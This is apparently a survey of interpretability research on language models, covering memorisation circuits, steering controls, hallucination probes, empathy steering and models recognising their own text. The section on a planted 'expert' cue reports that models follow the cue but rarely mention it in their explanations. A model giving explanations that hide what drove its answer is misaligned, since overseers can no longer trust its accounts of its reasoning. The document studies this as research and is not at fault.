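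They built two tasks around this point. The memorisation decision task concerns the choice of that next token, and the branch comparison task concerns what follows it.

| Task | Clean input | Corrupted input |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation decision | "… is a South Korean fencer": the model prefers "who", but the memorised text has a full stop | "… is a South Korean sprinter", from a passage the model has not memorised: it prefers a full stop |
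| Branch comparison | "… is a Polish weightlifter.": the model continues with "He", as in the memorised text | "… is a Polish weightlifter who": the model continues with "competed" |

The researchers looked for the smallest circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The circuits' size depended heavily on the measure of faithfulness. A token's logit is the score the model gives it before converting scores to probabilities.

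| Task and aim | Measure | Edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision: promote the memorised token | Its logit minus the preferred token's | 141 (0.43%) | 0.95 |
| Decision: promote the memorised token | Its logit alone | 1,923 (5.92%) | 0.89 |
| Decision: restore the preferred token | The preferred token's logit | 1,923 (5.92%) | 0.94 |
| Branch: suppress recitation | The memorised token's logit | 78 (0.24%) | 0.96 |
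| Branch: suppress recitation | How often the memorised token ranks first | 14 (0.04%) | 0.98 |
| Branch: induce recitation | The memorised token's logit | 141 (0.43%) | 0.95 |
| Branch: induce recitation | How rarely the diverging token ranks first | 14 (0.04%) | 1.00 |

Randomly chosen edges had a faithfulness near zero, so the circuits contain information about the tasks. However, the result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because the 14 edges could score well just by displacing the diverging token, even if a token other than the memorised one replaced it.

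Both tasks may also have little to do with memory. In the decision task, the corrupted passage is not memorised and shares only its next token with the memorised continuation, so patching from it may simply make a full stop more likely. The study scored that one token and did not check whether the model then recited the rest. In the branch task, the inputs differ in their last token, and ordinary grammar already favours "He" after a full stop and a verb after "who". The 14 edges may do little more than pass on which token came last. Running the branch task on biographies the model has not memorised would test this. If an equally small circuit switched between "He" and "competed" there, the circuit wouldn't be specific to recitation.

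### Transfer across tasks and corpora

When Lasy and colleagues used the 141-edge decision circuit to suppress recitation in the branch task, the memorised token ranked first in 13% of cases instead of 97%. The rate for corrupted inputs was also 13%, so faithfulness was 1.00.

Transfer in the other direction was weaker. On the decision task, the memorised token's logit is normally 1.36 below the preferred token's, and on the corrupted input it is 4.32 above. The 14-edge branch circuit put it 0.98 above, which gives a faithfulness of 2.34/5.68, or 0.41. This overstates the effect, because the memorised token's own logit fell from 11.66 to 8.68 and ended up higher only because the preferred token's logit fell further.

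Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits that can start recitation can also maintain it, but the reverse does not hold. Part of this asymmetry comes from circuit size. The branch circuit with 141 edges reached 0.73 on the decision task, so the comparison at equal edge counts is 1.00 against 0.73.

They then tried the circuits on other parts of the Pile, using the branch task. The table shows how often the memorised token ranked first.

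| Text | Clean input | Suppressed, 14 edges | Corrupted input | Induced, 14 edges | Induced, 141 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 77.6% | 10.2% | 9.9% | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Enron emails | 86.4% | 20.5% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 51.5% |
| Common Crawl web pages | 90.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 23.8% | 47.4% |

Suppression carried over almost completely, but induction was much less successful. Lasy and colleagues suggest that suppression may work by promoting other tokens, whereas induction depends on the kind of text. Damage probably also explains some of the suppression. After suppression on Common Crawl, the token the model normally prefers after diverging was its first choice in only 18.0% of cases, compared with 82.3% on the corrupted inputs. In at least 77% of cases, the model chose a token that belonged to neither continuation.

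### The trigger and the stored text

Fourteen edges cannot hold thousands of passages, so Lasy and colleagues propose that these edges are a trigger that controls whether the model uses memorised text, while the text is spread through the rest of the model. Earlier work found that memorised passages were hard to alter even by changing the weights most involved in them, which would fit with the text being spread out.

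The method itself makes a small circuit likely. Edges outside the circuit keep their values from the corrupted run, whose input is nearly identical to the clean one. Most of the network therefore still processes the same biography, and the circuit only has to carry the difference between the two inputs. When the researchers replaced the corrupted values with zeros or averages, the token they were measuring ranked first at most 0.15% of the time on the branch task. They attribute this to the unnatural activations that such replacements cause, but the result also shows that the circuit's 14 edges depend on the rest of the model.

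Eichin and colleagues stopped recitation in Pythia models with up to a billion parameters by ablating a single attention head in the lower layers. They also stopped it by setting about 0.002% of Pythia-1B's parameters to zero, which had little effect on the model's predictions for other text. They chose those parameters using the same 64 passages on which they tested the effect, so it is unclear how far this extends to other memorised text. They also excluded code and repetitive passages, so their results are hard to reconcile with Dentan and colleagues' view that lower layers mainly support guessing.

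In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed hundreds of attention heads that a model did not need to predict ordinary text. Removing 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads cut the number of memorised passages it recited from 5,540 to 473 and slightly improved its predictions on the WikiText benchmark. Removing the same number of heads at random reduced recitation even further but ruined the model's predictions. Removing a different set of heads, chosen with another benchmark, also reduced recitation substantially, which they take as evidence that memorisation is distributed. They report each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark used to choose which heads to remove, so the models may have got worse at other tasks.

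These results can all be true because a single wrong token fails a strict test of recitation. If an intervention lowered accuracy to 90% per token, only about 3% of 32-token passages would still be recited correctly, wherever in the model the intervention was made. Stopping recitation is therefore weak evidence of where the text is stored.

Finding one small circuit doesn't rule out others. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences like the one in which Juana's friend gives her the mango. They added a penalty for reusing edges and found two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289. Each was 100% accurate with all other edges set to zero, but the two circuits shared only 96 edges. The 141 edges for recitation may also be one of several sets that would have passed.

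### Memorised errors that rely on reasoning

A network that memorises an answer could bypass its normal computation or build on it. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) distinguished these possibilities by training small transformers on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. A model could produce one of these wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485, only by memorising it.

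The model learned to add first, and by step 4,000 it answered nearly all the mislabelled sums correctly, although it had never seen the correct answers. It began to reproduce the wrong answers only after step 5,000, and even then it still computed the correct sum. At the third of its four layers, the logit lens showed the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At the final layer, it showed the correct digit for about 0% and the memorised digit for about 100%.

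The researchers also used EAP to find separate circuits for correct and memorised answers. The two overlapped heavily, and the circuit for correct answers was often a subset of the circuit for memorised ones. A second task gave stronger evidence that memorised answers depend on the computation behind correct ones. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", the model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew. It doesn't need to identify Drew to recall a memorised wrong answer, yet removing the linear trace of Drew from the activations made that answer less likely, though the effect on correct answers was larger.

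The addition model stored the exceptions as small changes to existing neurons. One neuron responded to sums of 2,000–4,000 and 7,000–9,000. After the model had memorised a wrong answer to 3536 + 4028, the neuron's activation on that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern stayed the same. Replacing the upper layers' neuron activations with those from an earlier checkpoint sharply reduced memorisation but left the model's ability to add intact.

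Memorised wrong sums differ from recited prose because the network can already compute the correct answers and build on that computation. A memorised telephone number has no such computation behind it. The models were also small and trained from scratch, although a 500-million-parameter Qwen model trained on the same additions still computed the correct answer before replacing it with the wrong one.

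### Shared components and branch points

Overlapping circuits are weak evidence of a special relationship between two modes, because unrelated tasks also share most of their large components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. When they used EAP-IG to find the circuits, ablating the heads and MLPs in a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating those in another task's circuit. When they built circuits from individual MLP neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. But those neurons varied between examples, and the ones that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

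A list of the heads and MLPs active during recitation may therefore be much the same as the list for composition. The modes can differ only slightly in what these shared components pass on, and a signature may mark the point where the two paths divide. In Lasy and colleagues' study, that point is a position in the text where a full stop or "who" leads to different continuations. In Du and colleagues' addition model, it is the network's last layer, which replaces the correct digit.

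Ablating a shared MLP would harm composition as well as recitation, so a better test of a signature would intervene only at the branch point. The researcher would patch in activations recorded just before recitation, then let the model write 50 tokens without further changes. If the model reproduced the memorised passage, but did not do so when given activations from an unmemorised passage with the same next token, the signature would have affected more than the choice of that token.

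## Control comparisons and failed interventions

A strong intervention can change a model's output regardless of the information it carries. Researchers therefore need a matched null before they can attribute an effect to a generation mode. A matched null is an intervention of the same kind and size, applied at the same place, that lacks the information about the mode. Subtracting its effect from that of the real intervention estimates how much the information contributes.

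### A random direction that changes the output

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 500 stories each. Another language model marked the main events and labelled those that changed the relations between characters as social. The researchers then used probes to predict, from the activations at the end of each event, whether the next one would be social. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the probe's average precision was 0.679, compared with 0.370 for a probe with no information.

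To see whether the probe's direction affected the story, they added it at every token while OLMo wrote 100 new stories, and subtracted it in another 100. A further 100 stories received a single random direction of the same length, at right angles to the probe's. At the second-highest of six strengths, adding the probe's direction raised the share of social events by 17.13 percentage points compared with no steering, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.36 points. But the random direction also lowered the share, by 6.58 points (interval 1.92 to 11.16). Subtracting this from both effects gives

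adding: 17.13 − (−6.58) = 23.71

subtracting: −24.36 − (−6.58) = −17.78

The probe's direction still has a large effect whether it is added or subtracted. Subtraction appears to have the larger effect when the comparison is with unsteered stories, but addition does when the comparison is with the random direction. The calculation also assumes that the separate effects of the disturbance and the information add up, which is only an approximation.

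Like the animal-naming study, this one tested only one random direction, which isn't enough to show what random directions do in general. A different one might have raised the share of social events. The probe's direction also wasn't specific to social events, since adding it lowered the share of events that changed a character's thoughts or feelings (by 7 points) and the share that changed the physical world (by 10 points).

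### Five controls in order of strictness

| Control | What it keeps the same | What the real intervention has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | The prompts and sampling settings | The model's normal output |
| Random direction | Also the place and length of the added vector | The effect of any push of that length |
| Geometry-matched direction | Also the directions in which activations usually vary | The effect of a push along well-used directions |
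| Scrambled-label direction | Also the training activations and the fitting method | The effect of whatever the method finds without true labels |
| Patch from an unrelated run | A complete activation from a real run | The effect of inserting any foreign activation |

Researchers match the random vector to the activations' geometry by drawing it from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. If activations varied by about 10 along one axis and 1 along another, most vectors drawn this way would point close to the first axis.

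To make a scrambled-label direction, researchers keep the activations and shuffle the labels. With 200 recall prompts and 200 reasoning prompts, for example, they would randomly reassign the 400 labels, recompute the difference in means and scale it to the length of the original direction. Repeating this many times shows how large an effect the procedure can produce by chance.

Studies that copy whole activations from one prompt into another need a control patch. A researcher who patches from a derivation prompt into a recall prompt should also patch from a different recall prompt. Both patches bring in different subject matter, but only the first brings in a different generation mode.

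### A planted cue

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, applied the stricter controls to models' explanations of their answers, to test whether the cause of an answer also influences the explanation that follows. To make the cause known, Eftekharizadeh put a sentence before each multiple-choice question saying that a domain expert had concluded the answer was (X), where X was always wrong.

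Across 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate of choosing X by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama 3.2 3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B. Between 0.4% and 6.4% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert. A model might still use the cue while writing an explanation that never mentions it. Eftekharizadeh therefore fixed the answer at X, asked why the model had chosen it, and measured how far each intervention moved the probabilities of the explanation's first token. A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means it moved the probabilities as far as rewriting the cue to name a different wrong option, X′.

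One experiment copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the score by 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of rewriting the cue. When the copied activations came from a run whose cue named X′, the score moved by 0.189. The average of the two is the generic effect, and half the difference is the part that depends on the cue:

generic = (0.194 + 0.189) ÷ 2 = 0.1915

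cue-specific = (0.189 − 0.194) ÷ 2 = −0.0025

Nearly all of the effect was generic. Eftekharizadeh traced it to misaligned positions, which had put activations from the cue's tokens onto the question's tokens. A corrected version replaced the cue with a neutral sentence of the same length, and the difference between the two sources was −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022). A sentence recommending a nonexistent option produced a generic effect about ten times as large as the neutral sentence did, again with no sign that the cue's content mattered.

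The main experiment looked for directions. The cue can name any of up to seven options, so a single line can't represent it. Eftekharizadeh instead modelled the activation for question i with cue c as

h(i, c) = a(i) + b(c) + error

where a(i) belongs to the question and b(c) to the option that the cue names. Subtracting two versions of the same question removes a(i) and leaves b(X′) − b(X), the direction from one cue to the other. Directions fitted on some questions predicted the differences on others with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

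Two interventions then changed the activation at the last token of the question. Erasing removed the activation's component along the direction (directional ablation), and replacing swapped it for the component from the run with the other cue. The table gives the effects as percentages of the effect of rewriting the cue. It includes a fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested later under the same rules.

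| Model | Shift in answers (points) | R² | Erasing | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 0.94 | 0.00% | −0.02% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 | 0.95 | 0.28% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 0.97 | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.7 | 0.94 | −0.06% | 0.05% |

Only the three positive effects have intervals that exclude zero, and all three are tiny. The R² hardly varies between models, even though the cue changed fewer than half as many answers in the 1B model as in the others.

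Erasing the cue direction had its largest effect on the explanation, 0.28%, in Llama 3.2 3B. Erasing geometry-matched directions moved the explanation slightly the other way, by 0.07% on average, and the cue direction had the larger effect with all three random seeds. A study with only this control could have reported that the explanation uses the cue. But when Eftekharizadeh gave the options new random labels for each training question and refitted the directions to the same activations, erasing the refitted directions had effects of 0.18%, 0.22% and 0.17%, which is 61% to 76% of the cue direction's effect. These percentages apply only to the small effect on the explanation, not to the 64-point shift in answers.

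An effect counted as specific only if the null's share of it was below 50% even at the upper end of the confidence interval. Llama 3.2 3B failed because the upper end went as high as 100% against the scrambled directions. The other two original models also failed. The cue direction had no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B, and its effect in Qwen3-8B was negligible and often smaller than the nulls' effects.

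### Auditing the size of the edits

Two directions of length one can produce edits of very different sizes. For example, erasing the first axis from the activation (5, 1) removes a component of size 5, while erasing the second removes one of size 1. Researchers therefore have to measure how much each intervention changed the activation.

In Llama 3.2 3B, erasing a scrambled direction typically made an edit 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as erasing the cue direction did, so larger edits can't explain why the scrambled directions had most of the effect. In Qwen3-8B, the edits for the scrambled directions were 1.5 to 3.5 times as large as the edit for the cue direction, which makes their larger effects hard to interpret.

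The audit matters most for Llama 3.2 1B, the only model that passed. Its replacement effect of 0.05% exceeded both the scrambled and geometry-matched nulls with all three seeds, and the scrambled directions reproduced only 16–23% of it. But the edits along the cue direction were roughly three times as large as the scrambled edits and twelve times as large as the geometry-matched ones. If the effect grew in proportion to the edit, scrambled edits of equal size would reproduce about half of it, close to the limit for passing. Eftekharizadeh recorded a pass because the rules allowed it, and reported the imbalance alongside the result.

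This intervention is somewhat unbalanced because it copies the difference between two cues, and a null direction, which has no information about the cue, has little difference to copy. For a fair comparison, the researcher would have to scale up the null's edit.

The audit also suggests that the scrambled directions carry some information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels but kept the activation differences, all of which came from changing the cue. Directions built from those differences will tend to align with the activation changes the cue causes, so erasing them may remove some information about the cue. In the 1B model, the two cues' activations differed about four to five times as much along the scrambled directions as along the geometry-matched ones, which fits this explanation. Part of the 61–76% may therefore be a real effect of the cue. Eftekharizadeh, for a different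 reason, also calls the comparison a stress test that does not isolate the cue's identity. Reporting the cosine between each scrambled direction and the real one would help readers judge how much information the control removed.

Even a clean pass would not have shown that the explanation depends on the particular option the cue named. With the answer fixed at X, changing the cue to X′ also changes whether the expert agrees with that answer, and the explanation could change because of that disagreement alone.

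### Hallucinations that probes detect but steering does not correct

In the reverse problem, a probe detects a mode but steering along the probe's direction does nothing useful. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) studied this in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, using 500 TriviaQA questions and counting every wrong answer as a hallucination. The probes predicted wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.583 to 0.726. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted them better, with AUROCs of 0.711 to 0.761.

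They then steered each model along the difference in means between wrong and right answers. They added the vector at one layer, just before the answer began, at three strengths in each direction. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany wrong answers without helping to cause them, or that adding it once, at a single token, may have been a poor way to use it. Their measure of success may also explain the failure, because steering can't make a model state a fact it never learned, and GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the questions correctly. It would have helped to count how often a model changed its answer or answered that it did not know.

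The rate of exactly 0% is also suspicious because it persisted when the models sampled their answers with some randomness, and resampling alone should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one. Roy and colleagues describe neither a random-direction control nor a task on which the same procedure succeeded, so a fault in the intervention or the scoring is hard to rule out.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, measured whether Gemma 2 2B refused to answer or made something up, an outcome that doesn't require knowledge the model lacks. They asked it about 50 invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated invented from real with an AUROC of 1.000. Odd-looking names may have helped the probe, but one attention head also separated obscure real things from familiar ones, with an AUROC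 of 0.993.

Adding the difference in means between the two groups made Gemma invent more answers. A direction based on the output weights for cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. A direction towards refusal words such as "cannot" had a stronger effect, although its cosine similarity was only 0.12 with the cautious direction and −0.06 with the difference in means. Turning the cautious direction 15 degrees towards refusal raised refusals of harder invented questions from 13% to 60%, and Gemma wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions.

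Here the steering failed at first because the direction was wrong. Probe training does not select for directions that later layers use. But the direction that worked is only modest evidence about how Gemma normally refuses, because researchers built it to favour particular refusal words.

The same team also ran a test in which steering worked. Gemma normally wraps JSON, a data format, in code markers. Adding a direction that favours an opening brace over those markers removed them from every answer, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. This shows that the team's steering procedure can change behaviour, but raising the probability of the token used to measure success is easier than making a model recognise its own ignorance.

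### Partial control of empathy

Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, examined two aspects of empathy in written replies: warmth and understanding of the other person's experience. For each aspect, Jisun computed the difference in means between 100 high-rated and 100 low-rated exchanges in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. On held-out exchanges, the two groups' average scores were 1.33 to 2.32 standard deviations apart. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, these gaps would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.83 to 0.95.

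For the steering test, each model replied to 50 prompts and a trained classifier scored the warmth of the replies from 0 to 2. Adding the warmth direction at the highest strength raised the score by 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. The natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts was 1.10 in Qwen, so steering covered about 26% of it. In Llama, steering covered 8% of the gap, and only at a layer that the main selection rule had not picked.

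Random directions with the same length as Qwen's warmth direction raised the score by only 0.016 on average, so to that extent the warmth direction's effect is specific. The results of random controls depended on how they were scaled. When Jisun scaled a random direction by the spread of activations along it, the direction was shorter than the empathy directions and barely changed the text. Random directions of equal length changed the text about as much as the understanding direction did.

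Adding the understanding direction left the understanding score flat in all three models. Jisun then tested whether the classifier could detect a change, using 16 pairs of handwritten replies that were about equally warm but showed different amounts of understanding. The classifier gave the higher score to the reply that showed more understanding in 11 pairs, which is not reliably better than chance. It had also given none of 617 test replies its middle score. Jisun therefore calls the effect unmeasurable rather than absent.

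People did no better at detecting differences. Six volunteers picked the warmer reply in only 23 of 42 judgements on pairs written to differ in warmth, so their verdict on the steered replies is weak evidence. For now, the evidence that Qwen became warmer comes from automated scores, which may respond to emotional vocabulary as much as to empathy.

Although adding more of the understanding direction had no measurable effect in Gemma, removing it at every layer and token lowered the classifier's understanding score from 0.31 to 0.11, compared with removing random directions. It also shortened the replies from 100 words to 66. Adjusting for length barely changed the classifier's drop, but it reduced the drop in GPT-4o's ratings from 0.40 to 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Gemma may need this direction to produce replies that show understanding.

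### Two readings of a null result

When steering fails, the signature may be a by-product that later layers don't use, or the model may use it and the test may have been too weak to show this. A null result is stronger evidence for a by-product when the test was more likely to succeed if the model did use the signature.

Suppose the model is equally likely to use a signature or to produce it as a by-product, and that a test finds nothing for 95% of by-products. If the test detects 90% of the signatures that the model uses, a null result lowers the probability that the model uses this one from 50% to about 10%. If the test detects 20% of them, the probability falls only to about 46%. The failed attempt to steer how Gemma reacts to altered reasoning steps could likewise mean that the signature is a by-product or that the test missed a signature the model uses.

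A steering test can be weak because of its direction, as in Galeone and colleagues' first attempt, or because of its layer and strength. Jung and colleagues also tried to steer Gemma 4 31B, whose probe for social events was about as precise as OLMo's. At four times the standard deviation along the direction, steering had no clear effect. At eight times, adding and subtracting the direction both reduced social events, and most of the stories degenerated. If a useful strength exists at that layer, it lies in a narrow range they did not test, so the result is weak evidence about whether Gemma uses the information its probe detects.

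Steering can also fail when a model uses a nonlinear code. Suppose a model represents four states as points on a circle, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Adding (−1, 1) moves the first state onto the second but moves the second to (−1, 2), which is off the circle. No single vector moves every state to the next, so steering with one vector can fail even if the model relies on the circle. Copying the entire activation from another run avoids this limitation.

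Redundancy is mainly a problem for ablation, because a backup pathway can compensate for the removed direction. Adding the direction can still have an effect, so a study that tries only ablation may miss a signature that the model uses.

A floor or ceiling effect occurs when an outcome is already so close to its minimum or maximum that an intervention can't move it further in that direction. In Jisun's study, replies to emotional prompts already had high warmth ratings, so steering had little room to raise them. Eftekharizadeh also measured the full written explanations, which change only when an intervention alters which token is most probable. In Qwen3-1.7B, the measured effect was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 cases with the first random seed. These zeros provide little evidence about smaller changes in the probabilities.

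A positive control, a change the test should detect, can show whether a null result is informative. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguishes realised gains and losses from paper ones. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after a realised one. Steering along the direction didn't shift the model's bets consistently. The average bet rose slightly at every steering strength, including the negative one, and the median change was always zero.

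Walsh and Barkett then had the model classify each situation as realised or paper, a judgement that the direction should affect more directly. Steering raised the share of "realised" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. Since steering had little effect even on this judgement, its failure to change the bets is weak evidence that the model ignores the information when betting. Steering also disrupted the format of many replies, so they checked the result on replies that contained exactly the two numbers requested.

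The view that a signature is a by-product becomes convincing when a stronger intervention at the same place works. Suppose copying the whole activation from a derivation prompt makes a model derive its answer. If copying only the part along the signature has no effect, and copying everything except that part still works, then the signature is probably a by-product at that layer. The model may still use it at another layer or on another task.

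### Fixing the design before the test

A researcher who tries enough layers, strengths and nulls will eventually find a combination that looks favourable. In Llama 3.2 1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.18% on Eftekharizadeh's preliminary check questions, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.06% and the interval included zero. Jisun's early results also weakened. One increase in judged empathy shrank from 1.38 points with 8 prompts to 0.62 with 50 and was no longer significant.

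The following rules reduce this risk, and researchers should write down each choice before they see the test results.

1. **Divide the data first.** Eftekharizadeh split the questions into 202 for building the method, 298 for a preliminary check and 1,616 for the test, from which each model's test sample came. Jung and colleagues reused all 30 random seeds from their pilot among the 100 in their main experiment, so the larger run is not an independent replication.
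2. **Fix the layer and token.** Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to decode. This prevents a search for the layer with the best steering result, but it favoured layers 2 and 3, where the model may encode the cue without yet using it. Another option is to choose the layer by its steering effect on development data, provided that the nulls go through the same search.
3. **Fix the strength.** Erasing and replacing have no strength to tune. For an added vector, researchers can take the range from natural activations and set a limit on damage to the text. They should not raise the strength after a null result on the test data.
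4. **Choose the nulls and how many to draw.** With 12 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or 0.077, even if the real direction beats all of them. At least 19 are necessary to reach 0.05. The plan should also state how to match the edits in size.
5. **Set the threshold for success.** Eftekharizadeh required the effect to exclude zero and the null's share to stay below 50% at the upper end of its interval. The 50% is a judgement, but fixing it in advance kept the results from influencing it.
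6. **State when a null will count.** The plan should name the smallest effect worth detecting and a positive control that the test has to pass. If the control fails, the result is inconclusive.
7. **Run the test once and report every outcome.** Eftekharizadeh's software refused to repeat a completed test run. A researcher who has a better idea after seeing the results can still try it, but needs new test data to confirm it.

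## How models recognise their own text by two mechanisms

An instruction-tuned model continues its own text with more certainty than text from another source. When asked, it can also sometimes tell that someone else wrote the beginning of its answer. A single internal signal of authorship could produce both behaviours. Researchers can test this by altering the state behind one behaviour and checking whether the other changes. Asvin G. and Lindsey ran part of this test in Llama 3.1 70B and concluded that the two behaviours use different mechanisms.

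### Ruling out easier text

The experiment measured certainty by the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, with lower entropy meaning greater certainty. Five instruction-tuned models from different families, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Llama, one of the five, then read all the answers, and its average entropy was lowest on the answers it had written.

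To test whether this was simply because Llama writes predictable prose, the researchers had each of the five models read every model's answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. General differences in predictability can't explain this, because all five would then have their lowest entropy on the same model's answers.

Llama's entropy was lowest when its answers appeared in the assistant's turn of a conversation, but the gap remained when they appeared in the user's turn or without chat formatting. The base version showed almost no gap. Each of the five models still had its lowest entropy on its own text when instructed to be a pirate or a scientist.

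This is recognition only in a loose sense. A model's own text consists of tokens to which it assigned high probability, so the model could respond to that probability without representing who wrote the text.

### Model size and training stage

The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. This trend is less certain than the effect itself, because it relies on two or three models of each size and because all of them read the same comparison texts, which came from the five large models. A small model's own answers may be clumsier than those texts, which could raise its entropy and hide any recognition. Having small models read one another's answers would avoid this problem.

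Asvin G. and Lindsey tested four public checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B to see when the effect arises during training. The model's developers followed pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example replies, and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two replies more likely relative to the worse one. They finished with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

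| Checkpoint | Entropy on its own text, assistant's turn | Entropy on its own text, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base | About the same as on other text | About the same |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most |

The early appearance is surprising because supervised fine-tuning and DPO both train on stored text, not on text the model generates during training. The researchers suggest that training on the assistant's replies makes the model's predictions more certain when it writes in that role. The tokens it picks then have lower surprisal, which makes its predictions more certain still. The researchers tested the link from surprisal to certainty, but not the whole chain.

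### Representations of entropy and surprise

The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it beforehand. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.61. Entropy is the average surprise of the next token when it is sampled from the model's own probabilities.

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for both quantities in Llama's activations. They grouped activations into bins by the entropy of the next token and averaged each bin to get its centroid, then did the same for the surprise of the token just read. In both cases the centroids lay in order along a curve, so either quantity is easy to read from the activations.

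Steering towards the entropy centroids had little effect on output entropy. The centroids covered a range of 0.93 nats, but moving activations from one end to the other changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. If the output had followed the representation, plotting output entropy against centroid entropy would have given a slope near 1, but the slopes were 0.011 and 0.035. Steering towards the surprise centroids, by contrast, changed output entropy by about as much as the bins differed. High-surprise centroids raised it and low-surprise centroids lowered it, so the effect is unlikely to be the result of general damage to the model.

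The two interventions weren't matched, though. The researchers steered entropy only in layers 4–20, moving each activation by 1.5 times the centroid's distance from the mean. They steered surprise in layers 0–39, moving each activation by half the centroid's distance from the mean. Steering both in the same layers would show how much of the contrast comes from the representations. The contrast is plausible because the surprise of a token is fixed as soon as the model has read it, while the entropy of the next token depends on computation still to come, so an early estimate of entropy need not affect the final value.

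The curves also depended on which model had written the text. The researchers kept the model and the chat format the same but replaced the assistant's replies with ones from a small Qwen model. The centroids for Llama's own replies and for the replacements lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A surprise probe trained on text from other sources may therefore fail on a model's own replies.

### How surprise changes entropy

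To measure the link directly, Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, recorded the entropy H, and appended one token. They then recorded the new entropy H′ and repeated the procedure with 20 tokens, from the most probable to much less probable ones. The relative change was roughly linear:

(H′ − H) ÷ H ≈ a (S − H) ÷ H + β

The term (S − H) ÷ H is the relative excess surprise, which is 0 when a token's surprise equals the surprise expected under the model's predictions. The slope a sets how much entropy changes per unit of excess, and β is the change when the excess is 0.

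The slope a was similar for the instruction-tuned model in chats and for both the instruction-tuned and base models on web text. The intercept β was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in chats. Suppose, with invented values, that a is 0.4, β is −0.3 in chats and 0 on web text, and the entropy is 2 nats. A token with a probability of 0.05 has a surprise of 3.0 nats, so its relative excess is (3 − 2) ÷ 2 = 0.5. On web text, the relative change in entropy is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so entropy rises to 2.4 nats. In a chat, the change is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so entropy falls to 1.8 nats. A token with the expected surprise of 2 nats would leave entropy at 2.0 nats on web text but lower it to 1.4 nats in a chat.

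So an unsurprising token lowers entropy in every context, and entropy falls further in chats, as the negative intercept shows. But the researchers measured all 20 chat contexts just before the first token of the reply, while the web contexts stopped partway through a passage. A reply can open in many ways, and its first word often determines much of what follows. The negative intercept may therefore reflect the start of a reply more than chats or on-policy text. Repeating the measurement in the middle of replies would distinguish these explanations.

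The base model shows the same link more weakly. Its entropy fell as it wrote at low temperature, which makes sampling favour probable tokens. Entropy stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1, where tokens are on average as surprising as expected, and rose at high temperature. Post-training seems to have strengthened a reaction that the base model already had.

### Changing the verdict through stored keys and values

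In a prefill, a user or researcher writes the beginning of the assistant's reply, and the model continues from there. To study whether Llama can report a prefill, Asvin G. and Lindsey used eight pairs of prompts. One pair had an open prompt, "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and a version that asks about haggis. On the open prompts, Llama mostly chose the same topic, while the base model chose many. Beginning the answer with "Haggis is" also raised Llama's entropy over the following text more after the open prompt than after the haggis prompt. This suggests that Llama had settled on a topic before writing, and that the prefill conflicted with it.

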